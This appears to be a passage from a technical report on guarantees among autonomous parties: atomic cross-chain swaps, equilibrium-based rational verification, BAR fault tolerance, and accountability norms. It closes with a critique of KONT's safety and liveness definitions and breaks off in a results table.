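Herlihy calls a party "underwater" if it has given up an asset without receiving everything it was due. He proves that no party that follows the protocol ends up underwater, even if all the others conspire. Bob, for example, publishes his contract only after seeing Alice's. He can lose his bitcoins only if Carol supplies s before 5Δ, which reveals s to him. Alice's contract accepts s until 6Δ, so he still has time to collect the alt-coins. The same gap protects Carol. Alice needs no gap, because nobody can take her alt-coins without s, and she reveals it only when she takes the title.

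Bob's contract has to expire before Alice's. If both expired at the same moment, Carol could claim the bitcoins at the last second and leave Bob no time to claim the alt-coins. Bob also has to publish his contract before Carol publishes hers, because otherwise Alice could take the car for nothing.

Bob can make sure that by 6Δ he has either the alt-coins or his bitcoins back. This is a traditional safety property, and he can enforce it among autonomous parties, which is a counterexample to the claim that such guarantees are never available. He cannot enforce the liveness property that the swap takes place, because Alice or Carol can abandon it.

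Herlihy also shows that no coalition gains by deviating, provided that a chain of transfers leads from every party to every other. Without such a chain, some group would give assets to outsiders and get nothing back, so it would do better to keep those assets. For more complicated patterns of transfers, his general protocol needs several secrets and much more elaborate contracts. *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps* (Clark, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) identifies exactly which patterns can be carried out using simple contracts with one hashlock and one timelock.

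None of this refutes the impossibility proof for fair exchange, because the blockchains do the work of the trusted third party. The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **The ledger.** Nobody can withdraw a published contract or tamper with it.
- **Timing.** Δ really is long enough. If congestion delays Bob's claim beyond 6Δ, Alice gets her alt-coins back and Carol keeps the bitcoins. A party must also stay online: if Carol's computer crashes after Alice has taken the title, Carol can lose the car and get nothing.
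- **Assets.** The blockchain must control the assets. Herlihy has Carol live in a state that records car titles on a blockchain.

"No worse off" also leaves out the inconvenience of having assets locked up. Someone could repeatedly propose attractive swaps and abandon them, leaving the others unable to use their assets until the timelocks expired. This is known as griefing, and *4-Swap* (2025) proposes a four-transaction swap meant to prevent it and to withstand bribery.

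An atomic swap could protect the buyer of an e-book if a contract can hold the key that unlocks the file. It helps less when the purchase is a parcel, because a contract cannot hold physical goods. It does nothing to keep the buyer's address private, because a timelock cannot erase information the seller already has.

### Guarantees that depend on what the others want

Torabi Dashti and Mauw compare two arrangements. In the first, Alice cuts a cake and Bob chooses a piece. As long as neither runs off with the whole cake, Alice can guarantee herself half by cutting evenly, whatever Bob chooses. In the second, Alice tears a 100-euro note in two, gives a taxi driver one half, and promises the other half on arrival. The driver has a reason to take her there, and she gains nothing by keeping her half. But a spiteful Alice could keep it anyway, so the driver is relying on a belief about what she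 wants.

It is often reasonable to assume that other parties will act in their own interests, and doing without that assumption can be absurdly cautious. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose top priority is the passenger's safety. If all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the car's best strategy is to stay locked in the garage. Rational verification therefore checks whether a property holds when the parties pursue their own goals.

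The usual model of self-interested behaviour is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, where no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. There may be several equilibria, so an analyst can ask whether a property holds in *some* equilibrium and whether it holds in *every* one. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, a tool that answers both questions. The user supplies a model of the system and uses temporal logic to write each agent's goal and the property to check.

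A small example shows how the answers can differ. Each day, the buyer may deposit the money with an automatic escrow service, and the seller may deposit the key to the e-book. The service keeps any deposit it receives and swaps the two as soon as it has both. Each party's only goal is for the swap to happen at some point. The property to check is F *swapped*.

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
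| Can the buyer enforce the swap alone? | No | The seller may never deposit the key |
| Does the swap happen in some Nash equilibrium? | Yes | Both deposit on the first day, and both get what they want |
| Does it happen in every Nash equilibrium? | No | If neither ever deposits, neither can bring about the swap by changing only its own strategy |

Subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter notion, rules out the equilibrium in which the buyer and seller both wait forever. It requires the strategies to form an equilibrium after every possible history, including histories the strategies would never produce. Once the buyer has deposited the money, the seller can get what it wants only by depositing the key, so it does. The buyer can therefore always bring about the swap, and the swap happens in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

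*Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) covers both kinds of equilibrium. It also covers a version of the problem for a buyer who controls only one agent, where that agent's strategy is fixed and the task is to check whether the property holds for every rational response by the others. In the swap, it does hold if the buyer's agent deposits the money on the first day.

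The privacy of the address does not pass this test because, as with Tennenholtz's social laws, a seller who can profit from selling the address at no cost to itself has no reason to keep it private.

Checking whether a temporal property holds in some equilibrium takes doubly exponential time when the parties' goals are arbitrary temporal logic formulas, as model checking ATL\* does. It is easier when each party wants to maximise a long-run average payoff. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) shows that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as ordinary verification of such properties. A run can result from an equilibrium if each party earns at least as much on it as it would by deviating and then being punished by all the others together. The algorithm therefore only has to search for a path that satisfies the property and gives each party at least this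 minimum payoff.

### Selfish and broken participants together

A model that assumes everyone is rational fails if a single computer malfunctions. Research on fault tolerance allows for Byzantine nodes, which may deviate in any way and for any reason, but it must assume a limit on their number, which is implausible if every participant could gain by cheating.

*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) combines the two approaches for a service in which people back up their files on one another's computers. In its Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational (BAR) model, altruistic nodes follow the protocol even against their own interest, rational nodes deviate if and only if this increases their net benefit, and Byzantine nodes may do anything. A protocol is BAR-tolerant if it keeps its safety and liveness properties for all non-Byzantine nodes, however the rational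 ones deviate. A stricter class of protocols also gives every rational node an incentive to follow the protocol exactly.

Aiyer and colleagues assume that at most (n − 2)/3 of the n nodes are Byzantine and that all others are rational, without relying on any to be altruistic. In a dormitory of 500 students, one of the settings they had in mind, up to 166 computers could be broken or malicious.

The protocol by Aiyer and colleagues removes nodes' reasons to cheat. If a node does not send an expected message, the others stop serving it. Sometimes a node may choose between sending a long message and reporting a timeout. If reporting a timeout took fewer resources, a selfish node would always do it, nobody could prove that it was wrong to do so, and the system would stop making progress. The protocol therefore makes both choices use the same amount of resources. Nodes that respond late have to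 do extra work as a penalty. In tests, the prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten nodes in under four minutes, and the owner could recover the data even if three of them failed.

Here too, liveness requires stronger assumptions than safety. The core of the system, which keeps the nodes' records consistent, stays safe however long messages take, but it makes progress only while messages arrive on time. Rational nodes must also get more from the service than they put into it, or they will leave and the service will stop.

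### Unknown preferences, many equilibria and coalitions

Guarantees based on incentives, like Tennenholtz's stable laws, can fail if the designer is wrong about what the parties want. The BAR model tolerates some such mistakes. It counts any node with an unforeseen aim, such as causing damage for its own sake, as Byzantine, so the guarantee holds as long as there are few enough such nodes. It fails if the designer has misjudged what most participants want. Herlihy's protection for Bob is more robust because it does not depend on what Alice and Carol want. Only his claim that nobody has a reason to deviate depends on the parties' preferences, and for that he assumes, for example, that each party prefers a completed swap to none. *Cross-chain Swaps with Preferences* (2022) instead lets the parties have their own preferences among outcomes.

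*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) deals with uncertainty about how likely each action is to lead to each result. In its robust Nash equilibria, no player gains by deviating under any of the probabilities considered possible. This would help a buyer and seller who don't know how often the carrier loses parcels, but not a buyer who doesn't know what the seller wants.

When there are several equilibria, a property that holds in only some of them is guaranteed only if the parties settle on one of those. Aiyer and colleagues assume that if the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, all rational nodes follow it. This is plausible when everyone downloads the software from the same place, but much less plausible when strangers each write their own agent.

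A Nash equilibrium also rules out only the gains a party could make by deviating alone. Suppose the escrow service releases the buyer's money when an inspector confirms that a parcel has arrived. A seller who ships nothing gains nothing if the inspector is honest, and an inspector who lies gains nothing if the seller ships anyway. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but the two can cheat together and share the money. The BAR model treats colluding nodes as Byzantine, so its guarantee no longer holds if too many collude. Herlihy requires a *strong* Nash equilibrium, in which no coalition can gain by deviating together, and proves that his protocol is one. But the proof assumes that every transfer of value appears on a blockchain, so it doesn't cover conspirators who pay each other in cash.

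## Accountability as a relation between two parties

Once the seller has the buyer's address, neither a timelock nor a favourable equilibrium keeps it private. But the buyer can still have a right to complain and to make the seller explain if the address gets out. Chopra and Singh base a theory of dealings between autonomous parties on this right in *The Thing Itself Speaks* (2014), and revise the theory in *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems* (2021).

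### Standing to complain

In Chopra and Singh's definition, a norm makes one party, the account-giver, answerable to another, the account-taker. The account-taker has standing, a recognised right to complain about a breach and demand an explanation. For example, a patient may expect a hospital to keep health records private. If the records leak, the patient can demand an explanation and perhaps a remedy, although Chopra and Singh accept that a perfect remedy may be impossible.

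Each expectation has an antecedent and a consequent. For example, if the buyer pays (the antecedent), the seller delivers (the consequent). The seller is not accountable for delivering until the buyer pays.

An expectation becomes legitimate when an organisation to which both parties belong recognises it. Chopra and Singh give the example of a group in which the last person to leave the meeting room usually switches off the lights. While this is only a habit, the others may be annoyed with someone who forgets, but they have no standing to hold that person accountable. Once the group declares it a rule, whoever leaves last is accountable. For the buyer and the seller, the organisation might be the online marketplace where they met. A marketplace can also hear complaints, though it can do little more than expel the offender or take the complaint to a larger organisation.

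The organisation can hold a member accountable for a breach that happens somewhere it doesn't control. Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* describes the Ocean Observatories Initiative, whose members share instruments and data. A member who borrows an instrument may be forbidden to alter its software or to publish joint results alone. The project cannot prevent either, because the borrower has the instrument and can publish on any website. But if the other members find out, they can complain to the project, which can make the borrower replace the instrument or retract the publication.

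Dependence alone does not create standing. The buyer depends on the carrier's driver to find the house, but complains to the seller if the delivery fails, because the seller made the buyer a promise and the driver did not. Accountability also does not depend on the account-giver's intentions. A seller who takes an order without meaning to ship it is as accountable for delivery as an honest one.

### Why accountability might make autonomy acceptable

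Chopra and Singh write that "accountability makes autonomy acceptable" because a party may violate any expectation but then has to answer for it. They see this as a balance between chaos and tyranny. The seller can change carriers, rewrite its software or even keep the goods, and the marketplace does not have to inspect or control any of this. Each party can also build its own software knowing only what it owes to others and what they owe to it. Firms on a stock exchange, for instance, keep their trading algorithms secret, but the exchange can still hold each firm accountable for the orders its system sends.

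The argument assumes that someone will call the violator to account. This is another expectation about autonomous parties, who may not notice the violation or bother to pursue it. Chopra and Singh say that accountability is beneficial when the parties have the technical means to hold each other to account, such as monitoring, and are willing to do so.

Even then, whether the seller's autonomy is acceptable depends on what the buyer could lose. Most buyers could accept an apology and a refund. But if a buyer is hiding from a violent former partner, explaining the disclosure afterward helps very little, and withholding the address protects the buyer better.

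### The four kinds of norm

Chopra and Singh distinguish four kinds of norm: commitments, authorisations, prohibitions and powers. A commitment is either practical, where a party promises to do something, or dialectical, where a party vouches that something is true.

| Norm | Example | Who answers to whom | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical commitment | If the buyer pays, the seller will deliver the goods | Seller to buyer | The buyer pays and the seller does not deliver |
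| Dialectical commitment | The seller vouches that it owns the goods | Seller to buyer | The seller does not own them |
| Authorisation | If nobody is home, the seller may leave the parcel in the buyer's garage | Buyer to seller | Nobody is home and the garage is locked |
| Prohibition | The seller must not pass the buyer's address to a third party | Seller to buyer | The seller passes it on |
| Power | Before dispatch, the buyer can cancel the order | Seller to buyer | The buyer cancels in time, but the cancellation has no effect |

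A practical commitment without a deadline has the same weakness as any liveness requirement, because the buyer can never point to a moment when the seller broke it. A seller can violate a dialectical commitment as soon as they make it, for example by unknowingly offering stolen goods.

An authorisation concerns a physical action, such as putting a parcel in a garage, whereas a power changes what the parties owe each other. For example, the buyer ends the seller's commitment to deliver by cancelling. A party that has a power is not always permitted to use it. A shop assistant might have the power to grant discounts that bind the shop, even on days when the manager has forbidden them.

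The party that grants an authorisation or a power is accountable for it. The buyer who offers the garage must make sure the seller can use it.

### Why an authorisation can be violated

In standard deontic logic, the usual formal logic of obligation and permission, a permission is only the absence of an obligation to refrain. With O for "it is obligatory that" and P for "it is permitted that",

P *garage* means ¬O ¬*garage*.

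The seller does nothing wrong whether it puts the parcel in the garage or takes it back to the depot, because a permission does not oblige anyone to use it. A locked door does not violate the permission either, because the formula does not require anyone to open the garage. An obligation to deliver, by contrast, is violated if the goods never arrive.

Chopra and Singh's authorisation also places a duty on the other party. It resembles a privilege combined with a claim, two legal relations that Singh (2025), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, lists among the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's concepts. A privilege frees one party from another's claims, so the buyer cannot complain of trespass. The buyer also has a duty to leave the garage open, because a claim imposes a duty on the other party. Chopra and Singh describe an authorisation as a privilege, but only the added claim explains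 how someone can violate it.

They write that the granter of a power should ensure that the consequent is true if the antecedent is, and that an authorisation works the same way. Read literally, this would make the buyer answerable if the driver left the parcel with a neighbour and never tried the garage. They avoid this problem where they say instead that the granter must ensure that the authorisation "can be exercised". But a record of what happened may not show whether the seller could have used the garage, unless the driver tried the door.

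An act can also be unauthorised without being prohibited, unlike in standard deontic logic. If the buyer has said nothing about the garage, the seller cannot complain that it is locked, but does not violate a prohibition by trying the door. Chopra and Singh add that technical means can enforce an authorisation, but only social means (sanctions) can enforce a prohibition. This is right for an address the seller already knows, but too strong for prohibitions in general, since a lock also keeps out unwanted visitors. The claim would hold in general if "prohibition" covered only acts that the other party is still able to commit.

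### Traceability, responsibility, liability and blame

Chopra and Singh argue that traceability, the ability to tell who did what, is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, though some computer scientists have treated the two as the same. Suppose a packer in the seller's warehouse mislabels a parcel, the goods go to a stranger, and the warehouse log records who packed it. The buyer can call the seller to account even if the log is lost, just as customers can hold a network provider accountable for an outage that an outside attacker caused. And a perfect log does not give the buyer standing against the packer, who answers to the seller.

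The buyer needs to know when something has gone wrong. According to Chopra and Singh, accountability is meaningless for something the account-taker cannot observe. By that standard, the prohibition on disclosure means little unless the buyer, or someone acting for the buyer, can examine the seller's records.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) distinguishes two common meanings of responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is having a task to perform, and backward-looking responsibility is having a causal link to a failure. The packer has both, but the seller must answer to the buyer. In an example the paper borrows from Melvin Dubnick, someone leaves a bus seat empty, which causes two strangers to meet and later marry. That person is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will call them to account for it.

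Liability means being subject to the consequences that rules attach to one's conduct. The seller may owe the buyer a refund even if no one asks what happened. Chopra and Singh warn against reducing accountability to liability. If the rule is "keep the address private or pay €500", a seller who discloses the address and pays has complied with the rule and no longer owes an explanation.

Blame is a judgment of fault that the account-taker may make after hearing the explanation. If a hidden defect made the label printer swap two addresses, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the seller still has to answer for the parcel.

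Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Chopra and Singh leave sanctions out of the definition and allow the parties to add them as separate norms. For example, the marketplace might commit to suspending any seller who discloses a buyer's address. Keeping the two norms separate makes it clear that two parties can fail the buyer: the seller by disclosing the address, and the marketplace by not suspending the seller.

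### Information, debate and judgment

Standing entitles the buyer to an answer, but the two parties still need a way to obtain and assess it. There are many theories of how this works. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, analysed 210 papers from six disciplines and suspected that social scientists agree about such concepts more than they realise. Cranefield and Oren adopt his division of the process into three phases, which for a disclosed address might go as follows:

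1. **Information.** The account-giver reports on its conduct. The seller admits that it sent its customer list to a printing firm.
2. **Debate.** The account-taker assesses the report and asks questions, and the account-giver justifies what it did. The buyer asks why a printer needed home addresses, and the seller replies that the firm prints its parcel labels.
3. **Judgment.** The account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides whether and how to sanction the account-giver.

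The outcome can be something other than a sanction. Cranefield and Oren also list redress (correcting the error itself), compensation for the harm, and measures to prevent a repetition. A seller can redress a missing parcel by sending another, but if it discloses the buyer's address to a stranger, it cannot undo the disclosure, and the buyer has to settle for the other remedies.

Cranefield and Oren agree with Chopra and Singh that norms and commitments matter, but object that these capture only part of accountability. Someone who knows every norm between buyer and seller still has to work out which records to keep in case of a complaint, what counts as an answer, and which remedy to choose. A complete log may be useless to a human who has no time to read it. The account-taker also has to decide whether to complain. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport and takes 25,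 the passenger has no grounds for complaint, even if 20 was possible. If the trip takes 31 minutes, a complaint may not be worth the trouble unless the passenger missed an expensive flight.

They illustrate what debate can achieve with an invented earthquake. A robot carrying supplies makes way for a rescue robot, takes a detour, and meets a hazard that is not on its map, which delays it by several hours. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial map. The robot answers that a norm allows such requests only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The robot had followed the norm, so the operator changes the norm and lowers the limit to one hour. The operator also has the mapping drones fly more often by postponing their maintenance. When several drones stop working a few days later, it is the operator who has to answer to a supervisor. (Chopra and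 Singh would not call the robot an account-giver, since they reserve that role for people and organisations.)

Chopra and Singh could reply that much of this process consists of further norms. The seller could commit to keeping records for two years and answering complaints within a week. Cranefield and Oren themselves regard the duties to answer and to keep logs as norms. But such norms don't determine whether the seller's explanation is good enough. Chopra and Singh say that an inadequate account normally reduces trust in the violator, but they don't say what makes an account inadequate. The objection therefore succeeds for debate and judgment, but it doesn't undermine their definition of who must answer to whom.

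### Accounts that help to repair a system

An explanation can also be useful when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose a delivery agent cannot reach the buyer because a fallen tree blocks the only road. In *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021) point out that punishing the agent would be of little use. The organisation needs news of the tree to reach someone who can deal with it.

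The basic unit is an accountability agreement, AA(x, y, r, u). Once condition r holds, agent y may ask agent x for an account of the process u, and x must be able to provide one. The agreement has a normative side, since y is entitled to ask, and a structural side, since x must have the information. To have it, x must either carry out the process itself or be able to get accounts from those who do. A truthful report of failure satisfies the agreement, because x does not commit to completing the process.

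Baldoni and colleagues then add repairs to the description of the process. They write a · b for "a, then b" and a ∨ b for "a or b". A delivery is *packed* · *delivered*. If the tree makes delivery impossible, the account consists of the events *packed* and ¬*delivered*, and the repair might be to send the parcel by boat. The extended process is

(*packed* · *delivered*) ∨ (*packed* · ¬*delivered* · *sent by boat*).

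A run with the fallen tree fails the original description but satisfies the extended one if the repair takes place. Baldoni and colleagues prove that such an extension lets the process end acceptably despite the disturbance. They also prove that the account is available to the agent in charge of the repair if every step has a responsible agent and a chain of agreements connects them. However, the designer has widened the requirement to accept a substitute for the failed delivery, and the buyer may or may not be happy with a parcel that comes by boat.

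In *Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS* (2021), Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues say that associating accountability with blame is a partial view, and they program several repairs for a metalworking plant. In one, the supplier reports a delay, and a robot arm requests a count of the remaining metal plates from the feed belt. The arm slows production to 70% of normal speed if five to ten plates are left and to 30% if two to four are left, and it stops if there is one or none.

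Repairs of this kind cover only disturbances that the designer has foreseen. A repair can also fail and need another repair, and the designer has to end this chain somewhere. A more serious limitation for parties with their own interests is that Baldoni and colleagues call an account sound if the account-giver has access to the facts. An account-giver with that access can still lie. For example, a driver who overslept can blame a fallen tree. Cranefield and Oren consider the approach well founded for the information phase, but observe that it suits agents designed to share a view of the task. When the parties know and want different things, the account-taker needs the debate phase to question the account.

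### Patient transfers in a 501-bed hospital

Chopra and Singh apply their norms to a teaching hospital with 501 beds and 50,000 emergency visits a year, which Joanna Abraham and Madhu Reddy had studied. They propose a redesign but report no trial of it and no measured outcome.

The case concerns patients who move from the emergency department to the neurosciences department. A physician enters a transfer order in the electronic records. A third department, Inpatient Access, assigns a bed and notifies the charge nurse (who runs the ward during a shift) in neurosciences, then the one in emergency. The nurses hand over the patient's details, and the patient moves. The emergency department wants to free its beds quickly, while neurosciences cares more about long-term treatment.

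Hospital departments are supposed to tell Inpatient Access when a bed becomes free, but they often do not. A nurse who reports a bed near the end of a shift may face an hour of cumbersome work. In 2014 Chopra and Singh proposed that the nurses commit to the hospital to report each bed as soon as it is free. In 2021 they proposed that the neurosciences department make this commitment instead. The department is then the account-giver, so the hospital no longer has to establish which nurse did not report a bed, and the department has a reason to organise its shifts so that someone has time for the work.

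Chopra and Singh acknowledge that the commitment gives the hospital grounds for complaint but does not guarantee compliance. The nurse still faces the hour of work, and the hospital cannot complain about a free bed it does not know about. In their redesign, the hospital also gives employees the power to decline assignments beyond their capacity. Chopra and Singh introduce this norm for a different problem, but it might help more here, because a nurse who could openly refuse a late admission would have less reason to hide a bed.

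The other problem is that the records software does not alert the charge nurse when a physician orders a transfer, so nurses have to keep checking it. Sometimes they learn of an order only when Inpatient Access calls to say that a bed is ready, which delays the transfer. In the redesign, the operator of the hospital's computer systems commits to the hospital to notify the departments of transfer orders, and must set up the software to do so.

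This commitment looks easier to keep than the one about beds. Nothing in the case suggests the operator gains by withholding the alerts, and once the software sends them automatically, compliance no longer depends on a tired person's decision at the end of a shift. If the alerts stop, the nurses will notice when an order arrives without one. But the operator's commitment is to the hospital, so a nurse who receives no alert has to ask the hospital to raise the complaint with the operator.

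## Safety and liveness redefined through accountability

A seller who knows the buyer's address can always sell it, so the buyer might settle for a weaker promise that someone will be held to account if the seller does. Kafalı and colleagues use this idea to redefine safety and liveness in KONT, their framework for comparing sets of norms. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens "without someone being held to account for some infraction". Liveness means that something good eventually happens on every run "unless someone is held to account for some infraction". This report calls these properties qualified safety and qualified liveness to distinguish them from the classical ones, though KONT does not use those names.

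The paper gives a hospital example of each. Physicians can always open patients' electronic records, or else the network administrators are accountable for the downtime. Patients' health information stays private, or else the hospital administration is accountable for the disclosure.

### The definitions in temporal logic

Kafalı and colleagues state both definitions only in words. Temporal logic makes it easier to see what they guarantee. Let *bad* be true in a state where the harm has just occurred, *good* where the desired thing has just occurred, and *held* where someone has just had to answer for an infraction. Every run must then satisfy

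G (*bad* → F *held*) for qualified safety, and

F *good* ∨ F *held* for qualified liveness.

KONT contains neither these formulas nor the consequences derived from them below. The safety formula also specifies that the answering comes with the harm or after it, which the wording leaves open. A stricter formula, G (*bad* → *held*), would require both in the same state, but nobody can hear a complaint at the moment the seller sells the address.

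Both qualified definitions are weaker than the classical ones. If the seller never sells the address, *bad* is never true, so the safety formula holds without anyone being held accountable. The liveness formula likewise holds if the goods arrive.

### Why no finite record can refute them

Classical safety has the advantage that a finite record can prove a breach. Qualified safety lacks this advantage because, like qualified liveness, it is a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Any finite sequence of states α can be extended to satisfy both properties by adding an endless series β of states in which *held* is true.

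1. Every *bad* state in α now has a *held* state after it, and any *bad* state in β is itself a *held* state. The whole run therefore satisfies G (*bad* → F *held*).
2. The run contains a *held* state, so it also satisfies F *good* ∨ F *held*.

Suppose the seller sold the address ten years ago and the marketplace has ignored the buyer's complaints ever since. Qualified safety has still not failed, because the marketplace might hold the seller accountable tomorrow. The buyer can prove that the seller broke the prohibition, and so has standing to complain, but cannot prove from any finite record that the marketplace has broken its promise to hold someone accountable.

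A deadline helps here, as it did with deliveries. If F≤30 means "within 30 days", the marketplace can promise

G (*bad* → F≤30 *held*).

The requirement that someone answer for a disclosure within 30 days is a safety property, because once that time has passed without an answer, nothing that happens later can repair the breach. Qualified liveness needs two deadlines, because goods that arrive after ten years would still satisfy F *good* ∨ F≤30 *held*. The marketplace would have to promise, for example, that the goods arrive within 30 days or someone answers within 60.

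The 30-day deadline runs from the disclosure, which the buyer may not learn of until a year later. The marketplace could count from the complaint instead, but its promise would then cover only the disclosures that buyers discover.

### Who has to answer, and for what

The words "someone" and "some infraction" allow the definitions to be met without the violator answering for the violation. Suppose the seller sells the address, and the marketplace then calls the carrier to account for a late parcel. Someone has answered for some infraction, so the run satisfies qualified safety. A marketplace that penalised all its members every Monday for a minor infraction would satisfy both definitions whatever the members did, because another *held* state would always lie ahead. A single answer can also cover many violations. If the seller sells a hundred addresses in March and answers for one of them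 in April, that one answer provides a later *held* state for all hundred sales.

Kafalı and colleagues presumably don't intend any of this, since their examples name the party that must answer. A formula closer to the examples would be

G (*disclosed* → F *held*(seller, buyer, disclosure)),

with a separate formula for each address. This stops the marketplace from punishing the carrier *instead of* the seller, but it could still punish both. Protecting the carrier takes a further requirement, that the marketplace penalises a party for a violation only if that party has committed it. This is an ordinary safety property, though meeting it can be hard when several parties contributed to the harm.

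The definitions require someone to actually *be held* to account, but in the hospital examples the administrators merely *are accountable*. A party is accountable as soon as a norm applies to it, even if nobody complains. On this weaker reading, a hospital achieves qualified safety just by prohibiting disclosure. The stronger reading also requires someone to enforce the prohibition.

### How KONT compares sets of norms

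The formal part of KONT follows the weaker reading. It describes a system by its norms and by what its agents are able to do. For example,

p(*physician*, *hospital*, true, *disclose*)

means that the hospital prohibits the physician from disclosing a patient's health information. The letter p stands for prohibition, and KONT also has commitments (c) and authorisations (a). The word "true" in the place of the antecedent means that the norm has no conditions. KONT leaves out time: once a proposition has become true, it stays true, and the order of events doesn't matter.

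One norm is stronger than another of the same type between the same parties if it applies whenever the other applies, and if satisfying it always satisfies the other. The paper's examples include:

| Type | Stronger norm | Weaker norm |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The physician will operate and do clinic duty | The physician will operate in an emergency |
| Prohibition | The physician must not consult colleagues or disclose | The physician must not disclose outside emergencies |
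| Authorisation | The physician may open the record after authentication or with consent | The physician may open the record with consent |

A set of norms includes every norm weaker than one of its members. This is natural for commitments and prohibitions, since a hospital that forbids both consulting and disclosing also forbids disclosing, but it has an odd result for authorisations. In one of the paper's examples, a physician who may open the record after authenticating is also authorised to open the record *and operate*, because anyone who does both has opened the record.

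What the agents are able to do depends on the operating mode. In regular practice, patients can consent and physicians can authenticate themselves on the hospital's servers. In a medical emergency, patients may be unconscious and unable to consent. In a server failure, physicians cannot authenticate. A set of norms N enables an outcome r in mode M if N contains an authorisation whose consequent follows from r and whose antecedent meets one of these conditions:

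- it is simply "true";
- the agent can bring it about in M;
- N itself enables it in M.

Kafalı and colleagues apply this definition to a hospital that authorises physicians to open a record if the patient consents, and unconditionally authorises patients to consent. They conclude that the norms enable access to the record in regular practice but not in an emergency. However, the norms enable access in both cases under the printed definition. Because the patient's authorisation is unconditional, consent counts as enabled even if the patient is unconscious. For the paper's conclusion to follow, the definition would also have to require that the patient be able to consent.

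KONT then compares two sets of norms, N and N′, against a list of desired outcomes and a list of undesired ones:

- N is **as live as** N′ in mode M if N contains every relevant commitment in N′ and enables its antecedent. A commitment is relevant if its consequent entails a desired outcome and N′ enables its antecedent.
- N is **as safe as** N′ in mode M if the same holds for prohibitions whose consequent entails an undesired outcome.

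For example, suppose the desired outcome is that patients get their prescriptions. One hospital's physicians commit to prescribing drugs once they have authenticated, while another's commit unconditionally to prescribing drugs and treating the patient. The second hospital's norms are more live because they include the first hospital's weaker commitment, but not the other way round.

Neither relation is defined in terms of runs, violations or anyone who has to answer for a violation. Two hospitals with the same prohibitions count as equally safe even if one investigates every leak and the other throws complaints away. A hospital also counts as safer if it prohibits more, even if it employs nobody to investigate violations. The relations compare what the parties are accountable for, so they cannot establish that a hospital meets the qualified definitions in the stronger sense.

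### A result that does not follow

The paper's example for the safety relation has a problem of its own. The only undesired outcome is *disclose*, and the two sets of norms contain one unconditional prohibition each:

N₆ = { p(*physician*, *hospital*, true, *disclose*) }

N₇ = { p(*physician*, *hospital*, true, *consult* ∨ *disclose*) }

Kafalı and colleagues conclude that N₇ is strictly safer than N₆, meaning that N₇ is as safe as N₆ but not the reverse. They treat unconditional antecedents as enabled in every mode, so the comparison depends only on the consequents.

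1. N₇ is as safe as N₆. The prohibition in N₆ is relevant, since *disclose* entails *disclose*, and N₇ includes it as a weaker form of its own prohibition.
2. For N₆ to be less safe, N₇ must contain a relevant prohibition that N₆ lacks. The obvious candidate is the ban on consulting or disclosing. But *consult* ∨ *disclose* does not entail *disclose*, because the physician may only have consulted a colleague. By the printed definition, this prohibition is not relevant.
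3. The relevant prohibitions in N₇ all have consequents that entail *disclose*. Each is therefore either the ban on disclosure or a weaker form of it, and N₆ includes them all.

N₆ is therefore as safe as N₇, and the two are tied.

The paper's result does follow if the entailment is reversed, so that a prohibition is relevant when an undesired outcome entails its consequent. *Disclose* entails *consult* ∨ *disclose*, so the ban in N₇ is relevant, and N₆ has no such ban. The reversal also fits how prohibitions work. A physician who discloses a diagnosis violates a ban on consulting or disclosing, just as a physician who keeps a promise to prescribe and treat has prescribed. The printed safety definition looks like it was copied from the liveness definition without reversing the entailment.

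Still, a tie is sensible, because both hospitals forbid disclosure under all circumstances. N₇ adds only a ban on consulting colleagues. Such consultation is not on the list of undesired outcomes, and banning it could harm patients who need a second opinion.

### Safety against liveness in an emergency

The case that motivates KONT is a public emergency near a hospital. Several unconscious patients need surgery at once, the hospital has too few physicians, and there is no time to obtain consent. The hospital can give outside physicians temporary credentials, as guidelines from the American College of Emergency Physicians suggest. The emergency clauses of HIPAA, the US health privacy law, also allow it to inform relatives without the patient's consent. These measures help more patients get treatment but also let more people see their records.

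Safety and liveness don't always conflict. Suppose only experts who have authenticated on a hospital's own servers may operate there. If the hospital accepts statewide authentication, experts from other hospitals can help, and Kafalı and colleagues argue that this doesn't reduce safety, because the physicians must still be experts. In their next example, a central register of physicians replaces authentication, and the hospital prohibits anyone without valid credentials from opening records, which improves both safety and liveness. Eventually, however, the hospital can improve one only by reducing the other. Admitting physicians from abroad would allow more operations, but they would be harder to hold accountable.

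The formal relations capture little of this. Most of these changes only widen authorisations, whereas the liveness relation depends on commitments. (KONT has a separate relation, flexibility, which compares the outcomes that two sets of norms enable.) The difficulty of holding a foreign physician to account is exactly what qualified safety is about, but it doesn't affect the safety relation because it doesn't change any prohibition.

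Kafalı and colleagues also measured the trade-off with a small program that counts which surgical procedures a hospital can support. It uses two scores:

liveness score = supported procedures ÷ all procedures

safety score = 1 − (procedures by outside physicians ÷ supported procedures)

A hospital without restrictions would support 48 procedures. The program compared a strict set of norms, which never lets outside physicians operate, with a relaxed set, which lets them operate when the hospital is not in regular practice.

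| Norms | Operating mode | Liveness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Regular practice | 0.19 | 1.00 |
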